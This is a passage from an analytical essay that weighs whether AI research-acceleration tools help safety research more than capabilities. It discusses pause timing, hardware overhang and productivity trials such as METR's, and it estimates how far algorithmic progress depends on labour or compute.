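Work on laws and institutions, like campaigning, depends on calendar time. Even in the most favourable case above, the time available for such work falls by 8%, or a little over nine months in ten years.

Some people think the world lacks this kind of time more than anything else. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to have the world ready when it comes.

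The model can include calendar-bound work if we assume that it supplies some share of all protection and research supplies the rest. In the top row, calendar-bound work shrinks by 8% while research grows by 22%, so the tool still helps overall unless calendar-bound work supplies about three quarters or more of the protection.

That calculation assumes the two kinds of work can replace each other, which is doubtful. A method for detecting sabotage by an AI does little good if no law makes companies use it, and the law can't work until someone has developed the method. Where safety needs both, a 22% gain in research may not make up for a law that comes nine months too late.

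### When a month is worth more

The formula also counts every month of safety work equally, although better models can make safety research easier. Researchers can study behaviour that weaker models don't show and can use the better ones as assistants. Opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would leave safety researchers testing their ideas on outdated systems.

Even if safety research is more productive with later models, that doesn't by itself help the case for speeding everyone up. Suppose it is ten times as productive with the last models before the danger as with today's. A tool that makes capabilities progress 1.4 times as fast brings those models sooner, but it also brings their successors sooner. The time researchers have with each generation is divided by 1.4, so the total amount of safety research changes by the same factor as it would if research were equally productive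 with every model. As *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, when developers race each other, safety researchers have less time to work at any given level of capability.

The conclusion changes if a speed-up shortens the early part of AI development and lengthens the late part. Suppose a tool puts AI a year ahead of where it would otherwise be today. Dangerous systems might still arrive only half a year sooner, because building data centres, raising money and training new staff take time. Safety researchers then lose a year with weak models and gain half a year with strong ones. They break even if a year with strong models is worth twice a year with weak ones, and gain overall if it is worth more than twice as much, even though they have half a year less in total.

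*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Before AI of human-level generality exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, but afterwards they can examine the system itself and use it for safety research. Bostrom therefore assumes a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it.

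The rates of progress in this model are assumptions. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today, whom earlier medicine might save, so part of his case for haste is unrelated to safety research. Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The more practical problem for a research tool is that the windfall depends on the pause. Publishing a tool speeds up AI development but gives no company a reason to pause afterwards, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

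A second model by the Texas economist reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a laboratory should insert a twelve-month pause into the 18-month period and spend it on safety. Knowledge gained during an early pause protects every later system. A late pause is itself risky because the models already in use by then are dangerous.

In the main scenario, pausing at the very start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better, even if the final models make safety research three times as productive as the initial ones do. The best start moves well into the period, to about month nine, only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as models change. In that case, waiting until month nine instead of pausing at once lowers the probability of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

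These figures follow from judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, including the 75%, which is higher than most forecasts he cites. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to. Gan's period begins with an AI that can already automate software engineering, so his "early" month comes after much of what Bostrom would count as waiting. The system in Bostrom's pause hasn't been deployed yet, so it is presumably less dangerous than the models in use during Gan's period. Neither paper shows that a month of safety work today is worth as much as a month with such a system available.

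In both papers, the value of time depends on what researchers can do with it. In Gan's model, if safety research produced no protection, an extra month would only mean another month of running dangerous systems.

### Hardware overhang

Another argument for haste is that slowing down builds up a hardware overhang, the stock of unused computing power that Bostrom discussed in *Superintelligence*. A new idea, or the end of a restriction, could then make capabilities jump suddenly. Faster research would use the chips as they arrive and give people time to adjust to each step.

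One commenter under *against argument from overhang risk*, a post drafted in August 2023, tried to estimate this for a three-year pause. Three new generations of graphics cards, each giving four times as much computing per dollar as the last, would give a 64-fold increase. Better algorithms might contribute another factor of 64, and growing budgets a factor of eight. The largest training run after the pause would then be effectively about 32,000 times larger than the largest before it.

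That seems too high, because the two generations the commenter used as a benchmark came out two years apart, and three more in three years would be unusually fast. The post's author also objected that chip makers invest in response to demand, and that a pause would reduce investment in hardware, research and new staff. Another commenter replied that a realistic pause would probably stop only the largest training runs. Chips and algorithms would then improve almost as fast as before, which would leave most of the overhang in place.

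The author's other argument depends less on such guesses. People who worry about overhang usually think time with powerful models is precious, but many of them also expect the last stretch before superintelligence to take only a year or two even without a pause. Safety researchers would lose much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months.

History offers little evidence that technologies jump ahead suddenly after a pause. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled around the Second World War and then rose quickly from 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Rapid catch-up is rare because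 governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people move elsewhere in the meantime, and the input often improves more slowly without its main customer. The last reason applies strongly to AI, because AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips.

MIRI argues that even a real overhang wouldn't justify haste. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three reasons. First, an AI that needed much of the world's computing power to run might find better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand AIs to run, each smarter than people and thinking thousands of times faster. Second, if it is training that needs so many chips, the same chips can run many copies of the AI once training ends. Third, building more AIs sooner doesn't provide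 the understanding needed to align them, which MIRI says takes serial effort.

The first two reasons are good because they show how a jump could happen without any delay beforehand. The third assumes that safety researchers learn little from each new model, but people who value time near the danger deny this.

Overhang is a weaker argument for publishing a research tool than it is against a pause. If a team keeps its tool private, others can still use new chips and capabilities research continues at its old speed, so there is no restriction that later ends all at once. Spare hardware can also be used for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and can use much of the difference for safety work.

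### Why the balance can change

The model holds *a*, *b* and *s* constant until the danger arrives, but all three may change as AI develops, and so may the amount of safety work needed. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) offers a way to think about how much investment in safety a dangerous technology requires at each level of capability. The *safety tax* is the ratio of that investment to the investment in capabilities, both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months.

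Some problems need solving only once. Once engineers have good error-correcting codes, for example, they can keep using them on noisy signals with little further work. Computer security needs continuing work, because each new system brings new ways to attack it. Many technologies involve both kinds of problem, so Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low while a technology is weak, rise to a peak while much of the safety research remains to be done, and then settle at some lasting level. How hard the peak is to get through depends mostly on its height, but also on how suddenly it comes and how long it lasts. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, whereas one that reaches a thousand times the spending on capabilities would take extraordinary coordination.

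An 18% loss of safety progress may therefore do no harm when researchers are already doing more than enough, but may be disastrous near the peak. Cotton-Barratt thinks the peak for AI probably comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He also considers AI unusually *dynamic*, meaning that particular advances can change the trade-off between safety and capabilities. If AI systems learn to automate capabilities research before safety research, perhaps because capabilities research has clearer scores to train on, then *a*·*s* may overtake *b* just as the need is greatest. If they automate safety research first, a speed-up that looks harmful today could become helpful.

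Averages can hide such a change. Suppose ten years are left, and the first eight resemble the table's top row while the last two resemble its most harmful row. With the tool, safety researchers make 14% more progress over the whole path but 18% less in the final stage. The extra early progress makes up for the later shortfall only if the early work carries over to the final stage. Cotton-Barratt notes that some safety work may become possible only once AI reaches a certain level, and the shortfall in such work would remain.

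## Measuring whether researchers really work faster

In the model, *m* is the speed of whole research projects, but people who build tools usually measure a single task. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project and a tool makes coding five times as fast. Coding then takes 8% of the original project time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project goes 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47, times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times as fast. Coding would have to become six times as fast for the project to reach the 1.5 assumed for the experiment tool.

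The 40% has to be the share of time spent on coding *before* the tool arrives. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an AI agent, at four times the old speed. It puts the total gain at 2.5 times, because the same day's work would have taken 20 hours without the agent. But if the researcher also split the day evenly before using the agent, a project with the old mix of work goes only 1.6 times as fast. The 2.5 figure includes extra coding that the researcher took on because it had become quicker, and counts it at the hours it would have taken without the agent.

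The formula can also underestimate the speedup, since researchers can change how they work. Instead of arguing for a week about which of ten variants to try, they can code all ten. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is 0, coding can't replace anything else and the project goes 1.47 times as fast, while an elasticity of 1 makes it go 5^0.4, or about 1.9, times as fast.

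METR's (2026) analysis of AI use across occupations makes the second assumption. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cuts the time for the tasks people give it by an estimated 80%, but those tasks have a weight of only about 0.11 in all work, so output rises by about 17%. METR suspects that even this is too high, because people give Claude the particular tasks it is good at.

### METR's two trials

Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole piece of work requires timing the work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR-funded experiment that did this with 16 programmers. They worked on large open-source projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.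 A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, AI couldn't make the speedup look larger by producing wordier code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They reported their own hours, including time spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed the code, and usually recorded their screens. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so they worked 0.84 times as fast. Among outside experts, economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

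The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. Some said that using AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster.

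The slowdown result is now out of date. The trial ran from February to June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same people. The gap between perceived and measured speed is probably the more lasting result, though it too comes from only 16 people.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so AI may have made no difference in either group. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger.

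Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the speedup harder to measure. More of them declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Tasks had also become harder to time because developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

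The missing tasks were mostly the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understated AI's effect. The first trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to keeping important or daunting tasks out of it.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop participants from choosing their own, but the work would be less realistic. Another option is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, but that needs a lot of people. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments that randomly gave some of 4,867 developers access to an early code-completion tool. Those with access finished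 26% more tasks. Even with a sample of that size, which no safety organisation could match, the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

### From activity to finished work

Company records cover far more people, but they mostly measure activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year, measured in *pull requests*. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check and add to the product.

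By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Other things at the company also changed over that period, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used other developers at the company in the same months to allow for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

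Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They found a gain of about 12% when a developer started using AI and a much larger one over the following nine months. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. In projects begun before 2022, the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

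The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over the reviewing that people no longer did. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

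Developers undid more changes than before, but the number of undone changes grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so their share fell slightly. This is some evidence that quality held up, though some defects take a long time to appear. The evidence on rework is also mixed. He et al. found that AI-written code needed no more rounds of review than other code, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found it needed 11.8% more rounds.

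Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to published software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

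| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI, relative to output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

The measured gain is 180% when counting commits but 30% when counting releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If the same elasticity applied between coding and the rest of a research project, the project in the opening example would go about 1.55 times as fast, close to the pessimistic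 end of the range.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four online stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores. Perhaps the extra apps were poor, or people needed more time to find them. The study also wasn't randomised, and it provides little evidence about private company software.

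Coding gains may carry through to finished research more easily than these figures suggest, because a script that draws one graph, unlike an app for sale, never needs a release, and often nobody reviews it. But somebody still has to check that the author has interpreted the graph correctly. A large volume of AI-written code, at a safety group or a big laboratory, is therefore weak evidence of faster research.

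### Cheap work and its value

People also change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. The increase in value lies between the two speed-ups.

Suppose an agent builds an interactive display of some results in one hour, where a researcher would have needed twenty. The researcher is twenty times as fast on that task, but without the agent they wouldn't have built the display, because it wasn't worth twenty hours. If it is worth two hours of their ordinary work, they have gained one hour. Cunningham and Whitfill call such tasks "Cadillac tasks".

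METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking about speed and value separately. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

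The survey may not represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other participants came from its staff's networks. Still, if even the value figures are too high, as METR suspects, a claimed threefold speed-up might correspond to a fairly modest *m*.

### Measurements on safety researchers

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned a speed-up tool to safety researchers and measured how much research they finished. The closest measurement is METR's transcript analysis of seven of its own technical staff. METR had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, a coding agent, from January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without help. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff actually spent, depending on the person.

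METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on how much faster each person became. The figures leave out work done without the agent, and the AI judge usually estimated longer times than people did. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that person wouldn't have done without AI. The person with the largest savings tended to run two or more agents at once, which a trial that times tasks one at a time would miss. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much sooner any of METR's research was finished.

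A few other experiments come close to measuring this. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people try to reproduce published papers, including some in machine learning, using either an AI agent or only ordinary web resources. This is real research work under controlled conditions, but reproducing a result is easier to check than finding a new one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner test agents that do alignment research themselves, and they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether such automation speeds up progress.

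That leaves personal estimates, which can be unstable. The safety researcher who expected better tooling to speed up their work by 1.5 to 2 times had expected 3 to 5 times two months earlier. Their team was looking for ways to split a neural network's parameters into parts that people can understand. Most of the work was coding small variations on a method, trying many settings and checking the results. The team repeated this loop many times because it had more than twenty possible training objectives to test, with far too many combinations to try at once. An agent that could manage the loop would have saved a great deal of time, even if it never had a good research idea.

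The estimate fell when the team switched from toy models to real ones, because runs were slower and results less clear, so more of the work depended on human thought. The researcher still thought the original figure was right for the earlier work but admitted generalising too far from it.

The task-share formula shows how both estimates could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool makes routine experimental work ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 3.6 times as fast if such work takes 80% of it, but only about 1.7 times as fast if it takes 45%. That share can change within a few months, so the same tool can later have a very different effect on the same team. Neither estimate is a measurement, though, and the researcher was predicting what 6 to 12 months of better tools would do, which is harder than judging a tool already in use.

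### How to run a test

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* calls for more experiments that time people working together with AI, partly because existing methods can hardly tell whether AI helps at all. A safety group that wanted to test the experiment tool could do it like this:

1. Choose the finished output before starting. For an experimental team this might be a result that a colleague outside the project has checked and would rely on. Experiments run, lines of code and drafts don't count. Whether the result makes AI any safer is a separate question.
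2. List the projects in advance and draw lots for who gets the tool first. Everyone else gets it some months later. Both groups keep the AI assistants they already use, so nobody has to go back to working by hand, which is what drove people out of METR's second trial.
3. Run the test for months, not days. He and colleagues found that most of the gain came well after people started using AI, and a short test would also miss projects that slow down once the easy experiments are over.
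4. Count everyone's hours, including those spent on review, repeated runs and fixing mistakes. Record the calendar time too, since waiting for chips or for a reviewer can delay a result without using anyone's hours.
5. Keep abandoned projects in the comparison, and have someone who doesn't know which group used the tool judge the quality of the results.
6. Ask people how much faster they felt, but don't use their answers as the measurement.

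The fourth step can change the answer a lot. Suppose the tool cuts the author's own work on a result from 40 hours to 25, but review rises from 5 hours to 10 and rework from 5 to 8. The author works 1.6 times as fast and would accurately report that. But the total falls only from 50 hours to 43, so the team is about 1.16 times as fast.

A small group can't measure a speedup very precisely. Even with 246 short tasks, METR's first result had an uncertainty range of 2% to 39% more time. A trial that precise would probably detect a tool that makes work 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the time by a third, but could easily miss one that makes work 1.1 times as fast. Research projects also vary much more in length than two-hour programming tasks, which makes small speedups harder to detect.

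## Estimating how far capabilities progress depends on researchers or on hardware

People who disagree about *a*, the responsiveness of capabilities, often agree that AI progress depends on computing power. They may mean any of three things by it:

- Larger training runs account for most of the progress.
- Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need chips of their own.
- Extra research labour can't make up for a shortage of chips.

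Faster researchers could matter even if the claim about training runs is true. If bigger runs supply 60% of progress, better algorithms supply the other 40%, and that part might speed up as much as the researchers do. The need for experiments makes this less likely, because researchers who work twice as fast on the same chips can't run twice as many. If labour can't replace chips at all, extra speed soon adds almost no progress. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another, so it matters what each study measured.

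### Combining labour and chips

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *CES production function* (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For AI research it looks like this:

*Y* = (*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the pace at which algorithms improve, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labour, meaning the number of researchers multiplied by their speed. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute is *α*, a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on labour, or *labour share*, is 1 − *α*. *ρ* measures how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

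When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative and the inputs are *complements*. Adding labour helps less and less, and progress never passes a certain ceiling. When *σ* is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When *σ* is exactly 1, *ρ* is 0 and the formula becomes *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*).

Suppose researchers work twice as fast, the weights are equal and *σ* is 0.5, so *ρ* is −1. Then *Y* = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2), or 1.33, which means algorithms improve a third faster. The table gives more cases, all with *α* = 0.5 and no extra chips.

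| Speed of research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress, *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 30 times | 1.9 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If a tool makes researchers 1.5 times as fast, the effect on progress depends on the labour share and hardly at all on the elasticity. With an elasticity of *σ* = 1, a labour share of 0.25 gives 1.11 times the progress and a share of 0.75 gives 1.36 times. If automation multiplies labour by thirty, however, progress could be anywhere from two to ten times as great, depending on the elasticity, and that range widens as labour grows. Most of the published debate is about automation, so much of it has little bearing on an ordinary tool.

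The exception is an elasticity close to zero. At *σ* = 0.1, the tool speeds up algorithmic progress by only 8%, and at zero it has no effect. One of the few estimates from laboratory data is indistinguishable from zero.

### How much of the progress is algorithmic

The formula covers only algorithms, whereas *a* covers all capabilities progress, including progress from bigger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, training runs grew about ten-million-fold. Measured in factors of ten, algorithms contributed about 4.3 and compute about 7, so algorithms supplied about 38% of the total.

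Algorithms accounted for an estimated 40% to 60% of capabilities progress in recent years. This rough range comes from comparing algorithmic progress with growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 10 times a year. The lowest covers only the first stage of training, while the higher ones cover the whole process of building a model. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain.

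A newer method estimates algorithmic progress from test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The method requires no assumption about how ability depends on compute. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A single scale is a simplification, and Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

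All these methods attribute to algorithmic progress whatever compute can't explain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements. They trained small versions of the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind current language models, and swapped older components back in to see how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM network, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even after they added published estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

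Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to a large training run of 2023, they estimated that switching to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and that better balancing model size against the amount of training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct, counted in factors of ten. The extrapolation is long, because their largest test models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the estimated difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs by 25%.

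If many gains appear only at large scale, faster researchers matter less than you would expect from the 40% to 60% figure. Researchers need a large experiment to discover a method that looks unremarkable in a small one, and the method achieves little until somebody has the chips for a large training run. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, further algorithmic improvements add nothing until compute catches up, so faster researchers would only build up ideas that have to wait for hardware.

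The appendix also gives a reason for doubt, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, they would look for ways to improve small runs, as academic groups already do. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 gives this some support, since it comes to about 2.5 times a year on a model tiny by current standards. However, the people who speed up GPT-2 may be borrowing ideas that laboratories found with much larger budgets.

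### What laboratories spend on researchers

Laboratories hired more people and bought more chips over the same years, so none of these studies can show how much of the algorithmic progress came from labour. Spending can be used to make a rough estimate. A laboratory that wanted the most progress for its money would divide its budget so that another million dollars would advance its research equally whether spent on salaries or chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research increases when that input increases by 1%. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models, so on this assumption 1% more labour would give about 0.33% more research.

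That number is less certain than the derivation. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their whole research budgets among salaries, experiments and running AI assistants. Spending on assistants is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. This money is spent on chips, but it is more like spending on labour.

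The one-third figure could also be too low for a tool that makes people faster. Companies can hire more researchers but can hardly find ones who think twice as fast, so they may lack speed even when they have as many people as they want. Extra people also duplicate each other's work and need coordinating.

### Laboratory data on replacing chips with labour

A laboratory's spending at one moment gives the labour share but not the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories responded to changing prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If chips can easily do the work of people, laboratories should have shifted heavily towards chips. In their model, a laboratory that keeps its costs down satisfies

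ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*q*) + a constant,

where *w* is the wage and *q* is the price of a unit of compute. Plotting one logarithm against the other gives a line whose slope is *σ*.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But models grew enormously over those years, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. So Whitfill and Wu also made an estimate that replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-size experiments (as large as the biggest training runs) that a laboratory had enough compute to run. The elasticity fell to −0.10. It can't be negative in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace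 experiments at all.

The two versions conflict because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier-size experiment. A unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like they were substituting compute for researchers. A frontier-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as if they could not use researchers instead.

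The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

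The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

With equal weights, the experiment tool would speed up algorithmic progress by 24% if the elasticity is 2.58 and by 22% if it is 0.89. The speedup would be much different only under the estimate near zero, which depends most on the assumption about research compute.

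Two tests of AI agents give more direct evidence about whether more thinking can reduce the hardware needed. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 used compute more efficiently when it was allowed to reason for longer. The most elaborate setting was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the next one down and cost 53% more in total. The uncertainty range for that efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so the most elaborate setting may not have been more efficient at all.

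Cunningham and colleagues describe the other test, in which METR's agents tried to make a small language model train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but had mostly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Money spent on human labour kept producing gains for much longer. Extra thought seems able to partly replace experiments, but how much it can replace seems to depend on whether humans or AI agents do the thinking.

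### Forethought's case against a hard limit

Forethought is interested in the elasticity because of a possible *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. Its paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* names two main obstacles: the fixed amount of compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new system. Faster researchers can do little about either while a run is under way.

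Epoch AI quantified the compute obstacle using an estimate from manufacturing. Labour and capital in American factories have an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.4. If the same value applies to AI research, a CES formula with equal weights limits the pace of algorithmic progress to 0.5^(1/*ρ*), or about 5.7 times today's pace, with compute fixed, even with trillions of superhuman researchers. Other estimates from the wider economy put *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives limits from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

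Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from factories are a poor guide to AI research. Those estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Economists find values of *ρ* closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever they have most of. AI researchers working at high speed might reorganise within days.

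Better algorithms can also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If a new algorithm needs half the compute to reach a given level of ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Researchers could also improve AI in ways that need fewer chips, such as by working on better data or on the software that lets a model use tools. The author concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher.

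A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to frontier size matter, and the compute those need doesn't fall. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell each year over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero if the improvement came from new discoveries. The MIT results make it less certain that it did. If a few old discoveries become more valuable as training runs grow, measured algorithmic progress can stay steady even while researchers are finding less.

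Recent papers haven't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour. The answer hardly changes the effect of the experiment tool. With equal weights, the tool speeds up algorithmic progress by 21% if Epoch AI's *ρ* of −0.4 is right and by 22% if *ρ* is −0.2.

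### What researchers expect

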